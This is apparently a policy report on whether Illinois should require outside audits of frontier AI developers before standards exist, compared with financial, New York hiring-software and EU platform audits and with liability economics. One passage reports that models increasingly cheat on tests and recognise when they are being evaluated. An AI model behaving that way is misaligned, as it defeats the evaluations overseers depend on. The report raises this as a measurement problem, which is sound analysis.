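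The EU code is the closest of these texts to the Illinois framework duty. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, assess their models against it and report to the AI Office. The code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it looks early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Illinois has no similar exception, so a developer in the same position there would depend on the leniency of the attorney general or a court. The code leaves much to judgement, including how much access an outside evaluator should get.

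*Frontier AI Auditing* covers audits themselves in the most detail. It describes four levels, based on how much an auditor takes on trust. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level, recommends the second level for the leading developers in the near term, and considers the top two not yet feasible.

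People from METR, Transluce and AVERI contributed to the paper, so its description of the standards for outside assessment as "nascent" comes from some of the people best placed to do the work. Others agree:

- More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators.
- The AI Evaluator Forum, in its AI Evaluator Forum launch notice, announced a new standard for independent evaluations.
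- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, wrote that prescribed standards for third-party assessments do not exist, and that differences in method make results hard to compare.
- Anthropic, which supported the Illinois audits, said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

The associations could quote all of this in their favour, but these statements are mostly about evaluating models or giving researchers access to a company. Both are harder to standardise than checking whether a company did what it said it would do.

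### Checking promises and judging safety

An auditor checking the bioweapons promise needs rules for how many releases to examine, how to confirm that the records are complete, and how serious an omission must be to count as a material deviation. People could write these auditing standards without agreeing on how dangerous any model is.

Deciding whether a model is safe enough means judging whether the threshold was low enough, whether the testers tried hard enough to get dangerous answers, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. These judgments require safety standards and measurements that people can trust.

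Those measurements are proving hard to make reliably. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR is among the most experienced evaluators, so a newly hired auditor would probably not produce a better figure.

Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. Evaluators then have to guess how a model would behave when it doesn't detect a test.

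The two tasks overlap somewhat, because some promises depend on a measurement. "We will run this test before every release" is easy to check. "We will not release a model that can do a week of skilled work unsupervised until we have added safeguards" is a more valuable promise, but an auditor can't confirm that the company kept it without a reliable way to measure the model's abilities. If the measurement is poor, the auditor can still report which tests the company ran, what the results were and how uncertain they are, but should not certify that the model was below the threshold.

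This gives developers that want a clean report an incentive to fill their frameworks with promises about procedure, which tend to be the easiest to audit. The associations have a point that such audits might amount to process for its own sake. But an audit limited to procedure could still catch real failures, such as skipped tests and ignored approvals.

### How much of the objection holds?

CCIA asked Illinois to settle four questions before requiring audits: whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to ensure consistency and accountability, and whether the state needs a licensing system.

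As of December 2026, the objection about auditors is partly right. People with the necessary skills exist but are mostly spread across different organisations, and METR's published work has concentrated on models, risk reports and incidents rather than on a developer's compliance with its whole framework. This could be fixed before 2028. An accounting firm could team up with specialists from a smaller evaluator and run a trial audit of a willing developer during 2027. The White House accord could encourage such trials, although National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord neither names auditors nor sets technical standards for them.

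The complaint about auditing standards is also partly right. General assurance rules exist, but nobody has agreed how to apply them to a frontier developer's records. A formal international standard may not arrive in time. ISO/IEC 42006 came out about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, and a similar wait starting now would end in mid-2028. Guidance would be quicker. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggested that the Illinois emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. A dozen or so pages on sampling, completeness and material deviations would answer much of NetChoice's complaint.

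Consistency will take longer, because nobody can compare audits until several firms have completed them. States also differ in how they hold auditors accountable, and Illinois has nothing comparable to California's registration requirement. California will require AI auditors to register from 2029, though Governor Newsom has brought some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

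The lack of agreed safety standards is the objection's strongest point, but it is a weak reason to delay the Illinois law. Agreed measures of whether a frontier model is safe enough are unlikely to exist by 2028, but the Illinois audit needs them only if a developer writes them into its own framework. A developer could make its first audit much easier by using 2027 to replace vague commitments with named tests, dates and the titles of the people who must approve each release.

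## What happened when audits were required before standards existed?

The trade associations want agreed standards before any company has to hire an auditor. Supporters of audits reply that requiring audits creates the standards, because auditors with clients have to settle on a method. Earlier laws provide a test of both claims. When a law forced companies to hire auditors, firms offered the service, but agreed methods took longer, and in financial auditing they arrived only after a scandal.

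### Company accounts in the United States

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to have an independent accountant certify their accounts before selling securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require annual audited accounts from companies listed on a stock exchange. Neither Act specified how accountants should carry out an audit.

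Auditors already existed when audits were required. In 1939, TIME's *After McKesson's* counted some 17,000 certified public accountants, who had passed rigorous exams but whose work was otherwise "virtually unregulated by law". They chose their own methods, based on centuries of practice, and their professional institute published a pamphlet on procedure in 1936. In April 1937 the SEC began publishing opinions to encourage uniform practice (SEC, 1968), but these covered accounting principles, meaning how a company should present its figures. Auditors still decided how thoroughly to check that the figures were true.

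The weakness became public in December 1938, when investigators found that many of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. TIME reported $18 million in fictitious inventories. According to COMPLIANCEdigital's *McKesson & Robbins (1938)*, invented stock and customer debts made up more than 20 per cent of the company's assets. The auditors had not counted the stock or written to the customers, and usual practice at the time did not require either.

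The SEC ordered hearings on 29 December 1938 and produced a 501-page report, which it summarised in *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940). By then the profession had already responded. In March 1939 the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members the facts it considered undisputed, but declined to say whether the auditors had done everything they should have. Later that year it told auditors to attend stock counts and confirm debts with customers.

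A full set of rules took longer. The encyclopedia article *Statements on Auditing Procedure* records that by 1948 the institute had withdrawn its 1936 pamphlet as out of date, that it codified its first 24 statements on procedure in 1951, and that it finished a booklet called *Generally Accepted Auditing Standards* in 1954. That was 21 years after the Securities Act, so the phrase that Illinois legislators borrowed in 2026 refers to rules that did not exist when federal law first required audits.

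This history favours supporters of audits, with two caveats. Accountants already had a licensing exam and common training when Congress gave them the work, and AI auditors have neither. The audit requirement also did not produce the standards by itself. *Public Accounting in the United States from 1928 to 1951*, a history of the profession, attributes the profession's development to "a series of external forces", including the Great Depression and the McKesson case.

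Agreed standards did not end audit failures either. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts, although its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had decades of detailed standards to follow. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing a lot of money if it upset its client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers firms that audit public companies, sets their auditing standards, inspects their work and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Act also barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and it required a committee of independent directors to choose the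 auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

The comparison with AI is weakest on how much auditors can learn from experience. American accountants learned from audits of thousands of companies, while Illinois may have ten or fewer AI audits a year. Bad financial audits are also usually discovered eventually, because a company with invented assets runs out of money. A bad audit of a developer's bioweapons testing might go unnoticed until somebody used the model to build a weapon.

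### Hiring software in New York City

New York City came closer to what the associations recommend by writing an audit method before it enforced the audit requirement. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's consumer and worker protection department delayed enforcement twice, issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing the law that July.

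The city's rules contained a formula for comparing selection rates. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city set no pass mark. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

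For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students in October and November 2023 to search for the required documents as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers were mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent other kinds of work. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

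These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The audit duty applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Two employers could use the same tool and legally reach opposite answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one.

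The published audits may also look better than the unpublished ones. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. An employer might lose much more in a discrimination lawsuit if it published evidence of bias.

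A formula turned out to be insufficient even for arithmetic. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. They found that:

- 54 per cent of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition, because the auditors had chosen different comparison groups
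- 83 per cent lacked race or sex data for some applicants
- 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data instead of real applications, and some auditors had produced the scores with a random number generator.

Over half of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so the auditors did not clear everyone. But readers could rarely tell how the software treated applicants to a particular employer.

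According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". City officials had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, which sent 75 per cent of complaints about hiring software to the wrong place.

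According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It saw no evidence of widespread violations and declined to start looking for any beyond those that people complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the law allows the city to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Wright and colleagues wrote that it does not.

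New York's experience weakens the claim that standards must come first, because the city delayed its law to write a method and still got audits that are hard to compare. It also weakens the claim that a mandate is enough. Illinois will probably avoid the worst of the null compliance problem because it defines the audit duty by revenue and computing power, so the attorney general could list most of the covered companies on one page. But the enforcement problem could easily recur if state officials read the audit reports as superficially as the city did.

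### Large online platforms in the European Union

Of these laws, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) most resembles the Illinois one. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Like an Illinois developer, each platform writes its own assessment of the risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and describes how it reduces them. The auditor gives one of three verdicts on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative.

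The European Commission published audit rules before the first audits. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors must justify the size and choice of their samples and reach a "reasonable level of assurance". The rules do not set a threshold for sufficient evidence. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), the auditors fell back on ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard that an Illinois auditor could also use.

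Platforms had no trouble finding auditors. All 19 platforms in the first round published reports at the end of 2024, and EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm that also audits hiring software in New York, audited Wikipedia. Many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*.

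The verdicts were harsher than one might expect from auditors whose clients were paying them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared both rounds:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall verdict negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
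| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in presenting the system as working. It first counted 18 of the 19 first-round reports as negative and later counted 16, a difference that seems to depend on how it classified two reports. Most platforms failed even though most individual verdicts were positive, because a platform can fail overall for breaching a few duties.

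Auditors were toughest where the law was most specific. In the second round, the duty to notify users promptly of moderation decisions and tell them how to appeal had the worst results, with auditors giving a negative verdict in 43 per cent of reports. The duties to assess and reduce wider risks to society have no agreed benchmarks, and auditors mostly checked whether the paperwork existed. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact". Albert found at least three first-round reports in which auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, without taking a position on whether the platform should have done an assessment before a particular launch.

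An Illinois auditor could avoid a difficult judgement in the same way, by recommending a clearer testing policy without deciding whether the developer should have tested a given model.

Firms also treated similar situations differently. The European Contact Group, which represents large accounting networks including EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised that auditors should often withhold a verdict on duties the Commission was already investigating. It said the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no verdict on their main risk duties.

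FTI ignored this advice. Although the Commission was investigating X, FTI gave negative verdicts on X's risk assessment and risk reduction. It found, for example, that X had not considered whether its policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people might create risks as well as reduce them. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second round. BDO withheld its verdict on the duties under investigation.

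BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025) spends about 60 pages on its tests and their results. X may have had reasons for changing auditors that it did not give, but no rule prevented it from replacing a critical auditor with one whose professional group advised silence. According to KPMG, X's second report was negative overall because of the number of open investigations, while Facebook and Instagram, in the same position, received no overall verdict.

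Solarova and colleagues found that auditors' methods varied a lot even for simpler duties. They compared how auditors examined YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on recommendations, advertising to children and the use of sensitive data. Few auditors tested how the recommendation software behaved, and a platform's own account of it may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

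DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms and reported that auditors found all of them compliant with a duty on disclosing paid content, although the auditors seemed to disagree about what the duty meant. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' published data.

Auditors have made some of the same complaints. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* reported that platforms had interpreted the law's terms differently, causing "significant variations in some benchmarks". KPMG wanted more official guidance on the risk duties and noted that some second-round reports still did not explain how the auditor had tested each duty.

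For Illinois, the DSA is good evidence that a mandate can bring in large accounting firms within a couple of years, but it gives little reason to expect good methods to follow by themselves. The auditors' own trade group wrote guidance where the Commission had left a gap, and it told auditors to say less in the cases where the Commission already suspected a violation.

Illinois may be a little better protected against auditors withholding conclusions, because an auditor who did so during a state investigation could leave the developer without the audit the Act requires.

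### The EU's postponed AI duties

The argument that standards must come first prevailed in the case of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act imposes duties such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" AI, including software that companies use for hiring and schools use to assess students. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies expected to meet them by following official European standards, because a product that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, but the standards were late.

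In June 2025, CCIA's European office asked EU leaders to pause the Act, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, used an open letter to request a two-year delay. The Commission refused at first but proposed a postponement in November. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the aim was to give policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. Danish Standards gave much the same explanation in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, adding that work on the standards was continuing.

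The Commission's proposal came close to what NetChoice later requested in Illinois. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the link to standards and guidance and kept the fixed date. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The final text was published in July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

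The associations therefore won a 16-month delay for stand-alone systems, but the duties will then start even if the standards are late again.

Companies gained time to prepare and, if the standards bodies finish, will have a much clearer idea of what the law expects. Meanwhile, the people the duties would have protected, such as job applicants, go without that protection, possibly for longer than 16 months. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, and the new law keeps this exemption, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company that launches hiring software in early 2027 may never have to comply fully, although under the original timetable it would have had to from the start.

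The EU's experience is only partly comparable to Illinois's, because most high-risk systems in the EU need only an internal check by their developer, not an outside audit. The EU duties also cover companies of every size in many industries, and an official standard saves those companies a great deal of legal work. Frontier developers, by contrast, have in-house specialists and already write their own safety plans. The EU also did not wait for these standards before regulating frontier developers, because its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

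The EU's experience shows the risk of an open-ended delay more clearly than the benefit. Its standards bodies had an official request, a legal deadline and many participants, and they still missed the deadline. Nobody in the United States has a comparable assignment to write standards for audits of frontier developers. A law that depended on those standards could be delayed for years, and the companies asking for the delay would have little reason to speed up the work.

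### What separated the cases

The EU's postponed duties have produced no results yet. The audits that have taken place differ in who set the method and who checked the auditors, but very little in who paid for them.

| | Who set the audit method | Who paid the auditor | Who inspected the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts, 1933 to 2002 | The profession, under pressure from the SEC | The company | Other audit firms, from the 1970s |
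| US company accounts since 2002 | The PCAOB | The company | The PCAOB |
| New York City hiring software | The city set a formula; the auditor decided the rest | The employer or software vendor | Nobody regularly |
| EU platforms | The Commission, in general terms | The platform | No dedicated inspector |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Nobody named in the Act | The developer | Nobody |

The audited company paid in every case, including those with the best results, so an audit can still work when the client pays for it. But client payment does put pressure on auditors, and Wright and colleagues cite air pollution research that found false data from outside auditors as well as from the polluters. How easily a company can replace its auditor may matter more. A US public company that changes auditors has to announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor, which makes it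 awkward to dismiss a firm for being critical. X had no such obligation under the DSA, and developers in Illinois won't have one either.

Someone has to keep revising an audit method after seeing how auditors use it. New York's formula did not handle missing data well, and auditors interpreted the same duty differently under the Commission's general rules. Within a year, American accountants closed the gap that the McKesson case had exposed, partly because the SEC was holding hearings on the case. A small group of developers and auditors could agree on a first method faster than a whole profession could, but it could also more easily agree on one that suited its members.

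Outside financial auditing, the New York comptroller's review came closest to an inspection. The comptroller's staff found problems the city had missed in reports that were publicly available online. Congress did not give a public body the job of inspecting financial auditors until 69 years after the Securities Act, when the Enron scandal persuaded it to act.

With so few developers, an inspector in Illinois could check every audit each year, whereas the PCAOB can check only a sample. But the inspector would need the auditor's working papers and the full report, and the Act guarantees the state only a copy redacted by the developer.

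## When does liability control risk better than safety standards?

A state could rely on liability alone, without audits or safety standards. Each developer would decide how careful to be and pay damages to anyone it harmed. Roughly this arrangement applies to people who cut down trees in their gardens, while rules set in advance govern most air pollution. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) used these two examples to illustrate economists' usual advice, which was to choose whichever method cost less to run. Suing one careless neighbour is cheaper than writing permits for every tree, but regulating a factory is far cheaper than having everyone who breathes its smoke sue.

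*Ex ante* regulation applies before any harm, and *ex post* liability applies after it.

### Four factors

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, made a fuller comparison. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors:

- Companies may know more than officials about their own risks and about the cost of reducing them. This favours liability, which leaves the decision to the companies.
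- A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, so it has little reason to worry about the part it could never pay.
- Victims may never sue, for example because they cannot trace the harm to its source.
- Courts and regulators both cost money to run.

He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, and that significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

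Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three factors into mathematical form. A company chooses an amount x to spend on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best if the company minimises

x + p(x) × h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that fears only lawsuits will instead minimise

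x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that victims sue after an accident and y is the most the company can pay. The term min(h, y) means the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. The two sums match only if victims always sue and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company takes too little care.

In the model, regulators cannot see how much harm each company might do, so they set one standard for all of them. The best single standard fits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. Regulation still works better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely enough, if companies have little enough money to pay damages, or if companies are so alike that one standard suits them all.

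For frontier AI these factors conflict. Developers know far more than officials about their own models, which favours liability. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Officials may also know things that developers don't, such as how close a terrorist group is to building a weapon. When Shavell extended his model to include a danger that only the regulator can measure, regulation could correct for companies that underestimated it.

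Developers' limited ability to pay favours regulation over liability, at least for the largest disasters. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses companies that are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay the full judgment against them, even with insurance. The Illinois definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion in property damage, which the biggest developers could probably pay, but none could pay for a pandemic. Much of a developer's value also depends on what investors expect it to earn, and those expectations could collapse after a disaster, just as victims filed their claims.

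Lawsuits over AI disasters are uncertain too, because an attacker might have used models from several companies, or run a downloaded model, leaving its developer no record of the use.

Administrative cost can favor either safety standards or liability. Ball observes that so few companies build frontier models that the law could keep track of them without a massive increase in government capacity. A regulator might even write a separate standard for each one. But Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argued that negligence is cheaper to enforce because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has happened, whereas inspectors must also check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

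### A $60 million precaution

Suppose a developer could install a monitoring system for $60 million a year that would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 0.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The system would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year (0.2 per cent of $50 billion), so it is worth buying.

The table shows how much four companies would save in expected damages, if each had to pay for any accident it caused.

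| Company | Yearly saving in expected damages | Buys the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, and victims always sue | $100 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $20 billion, and victims always sue | $40 million | No |
| Can pay in full, but victims sue half the time | $50 million | No |
| Can pay only $20 billion, and victims sue half the time | $20 million | No |

A company buys the system only if it expects an accident to cost it more than $30 billion on average, because 0.2 per cent of $30 billion is $60 million. A rule requiring all four companies to buy the system would correct the last three decisions.

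Now suppose the system really costs $150 million a year because it slows down every customer's work, which officials overlooked. The company that can pay in full, and that victims always sue, would compare that cost with its saving of $100 million and rightly decline to buy the system. A rule requiring the purchase would waste $50 million a year.

Officials therefore need some confidence in their estimate. If a company would otherwise go without the system, the rule gains $40 million a year when the cost is $60 million and loses $50 million when the cost is $150 million. On average, the rule is worth having only if the lower cost is at least 56 per cent likely. In practice nobody can measure the chance of a frontier AI disaster closely enough to tell 0.5 per cent from 0.3 per cent, so the company and the regulator would also be guessing at the benefit.

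A company that promised this system and then dropped it would save $60 million a year and risk the maximum Illinois penalty of $3 million, unless the state could count several violations. For the company that can pay only $20 billion, $40 million in expected damages plus a certain $3 million fine is still less than the $60 million saved. The fine would have to exceed $20 million a year to change that company's decision.

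An audit might do more good by helping victims to sue. The company that can pay in full, but that victims sue only half the time, would buy the system if the chance of a lawsuit rose above 60 per cent. A published audit report showing that the system was missing could raise it that far. The report could not change the decision of the company that victims always sue but that can pay only $20 billion, because that company already expects to lose everything it has after an accident.

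### A standard that arrives after the accident

The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, so it gains more from being careful.

Suppose courts reliably treat the monitoring system as reasonable care, so that a company using it expects to pay no damages. The company that can pay only $20 billion, and whose victims always sue, expects to pay $100 million a year without the system (0.5 per cent of $20 billion), so it spends the $60 million. The company that can pay in full, but whose victims sue half the time, also spends the $60 million, because it would otherwise expect to pay $125 million. Only the company that can pay just $20 billion and whose victims sue half the time still goes without the system, because it expects to pay $50 million.

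This effect is weaker because victims normally have to show that the company's carelessness probably caused their harm. In the example, three accidents in five would have happened even with the system, so the company could argue that leaving it out probably made no difference. Victims would need evidence about how their own accident happened.

The company also has to know beforehand that the monitoring system counts as reasonable care, and usually nobody has told it. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides what speed was reasonable in the conditions. In AI policy, the word "standard" usually means almost the opposite, since a safety standard that an agency publishes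 in advance is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

Rules cost more to create than norms that courts fill in later, but those norms cost more to use, because each company has to work out what they require and a court then has to apply them to past conduct. According to Kaplow, people are more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

Writing a rule is therefore most worthwhile when many people face the same decision many times, as drivers do. The case is weaker for a few developers who change their methods every few months, because a detailed rule on how to test one generation of models might govern only a handful of decisions before it went out of date. But waiting for a court to fill in the details is a poor plan if the court can only do so after thousands of deaths.

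Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a rule is set from how detailed it is. Under this distinction, CCIA's warning about writing technical rules into law too early is mainly about detail. A legislature can set a simple duty in advance, such as testing before release whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and leave the choice of test open.

In a negligence case, the court decides after the event what standard of care the defendant should have met. Surgeons, builders and software companies are all subject to negligence law, so Chamber of Progress's complaint of "all liability and no standards" describes the ordinary legal position of most businesses. Courts can do without a written standard because they can look at what other careful firms do, and a company pays damages only if somebody was hurt.

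A company can owe civil penalties even when nobody was hurt, so a legislature that creates them has more reason to specify in advance what companies must do. Illinois mostly does this, but it doesn't specify what counts as a proper audit.

### What uncertainty does to a company's choices

Kolstad and colleagues showed that uncertainty about what a court will require can push a company toward more care or less. In their model, extra care makes accidents less likely (the injury effect) and makes a court less likely to find the company careless if an accident happens (the liability effect).

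Suppose victims always sue the company and it can pay in full, but it has a 50 per cent chance of losing in court whatever precautions it takes. The monitoring system would save it $50 million in expected damages, half of the $100 million in harm that the system prevents, and the company would not buy it. If the system instead cut the company's chance of losing from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, its expected damages would fall from $200 million a year to $75 million. The company would save $125 million, so it would buy the system even at $120 million, which is more than the harm prevented.

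Kolstad and colleagues proved that uncertainty leads to too little care when it is large enough and too much care when it is small enough. They gave genetic engineering, then new, as an example of large uncertainty, and car accidents, which courts have long handled, as an example of small uncertainty. Frontier AI is much closer to genetic engineering in 1987 than to car accidents.

A safety standard set in advance helps when companies are very uncertain how much care a court will require. A company that knows a court will accept nothing below the official minimum takes more care, and it may exceed the minimum because a court could still require more. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that regulators should usually set the minimum below the ideal level of care and rely on the fear of lawsuits to make up the difference. If companies were already taking too much care, adding a standard would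 increase the waste.

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment on the published version of the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needed one further, mild assumption, and supplied it. The model also ignores bankruptcy and assumes that regulators make no mistakes, which are bigger omissions that its creators acknowledged.

### Using both

Shavell reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. When his model combines liability with a safety standard, low-risk companies do what the standard requires, while high-risk companies do more because they fear paying damages. Regulators can then set a lower standard than they would need without lawsuits, which saves low-risk companies money.

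Liability lets regulators set a lower safety standard only if the fear of damages pushes some companies above it. If companies can pay for little of the harm, or victims seldom sue, lawsuits add nothing and regulators have to set the standard as high as they would without them. For harms so new that their consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic, Kolstad and colleagues similarly argued that regulation has to control the risk alone if victims have no chance of winning a lawsuit.

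The right mix of liability and safety standards depends on the size of the disaster. Lawsuits probably give a large developer good reason to prevent a $1 billion accident, so adding a modest safety standard could be enough. That standard would leave a large gap for a $500 billion accident, because no developer would expect to pay more than a fraction of the damages. Illinois has no minimum level of safety for either case.

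Damages also cannot compensate a person who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* found that negligence alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury, and that the best policy may combine liability with safety rules. The argument applies to people who can affect their own exposure to the danger. Few victims of an engineered pandemic could do that, so the argument has limited relevance to catastrophic AI risk.

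American law combines liability with safety standards in many fields. Drug companies have to test a medicine before they can sell it, and can still owe damages to patients it injures. Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in the scale of the possible harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry owes for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but leaves harm above it uncompensated. It also weakens the deterrent effect of damages, as a shortage of assets would, so the nuclear industry depends heavily on inspection and licensing.

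### What does the law already require of an AI developer?

American developers can already owe damages under negligence law. An injured person has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it acted carelessly, and that the carelessness caused the injury. All three are hard to prove if a criminal used the model to cause the harm. Courts sometimes excuse a developer when someone else deliberately does the damage, but they sometimes hold it responsible because it should have foreseen the crime.

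Product liability is the other main route. Someone claiming a defective design often has to show that the maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost, which makes the claim similar to negligence. Courts have not settled to what extent a chatbot or a model counts as a product rather than a service.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but don't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.

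BSA's complaint that manufacturers can be liable after taking every reasonable precaution applies more to this law than to American design claims. The directive includes a defence for defects that were undiscoverable with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

The directive would do little about the largest disasters. It covers individuals' losses from death, injury, damage to personal property and loss of data, but not business losses, so it would exclude most of the cost of a cyberattack on a power grid. It does not ensure that a company can pay the damages it owes. The EU also abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025.

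### How does a voluntary promise become evidence?

In a negligence case, the two sides argue over what a careful company would have done. To decide, a court can consider industry custom, voluntary standards and the company's own policies. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" for this reason, and they name NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a document that could have weight in court.

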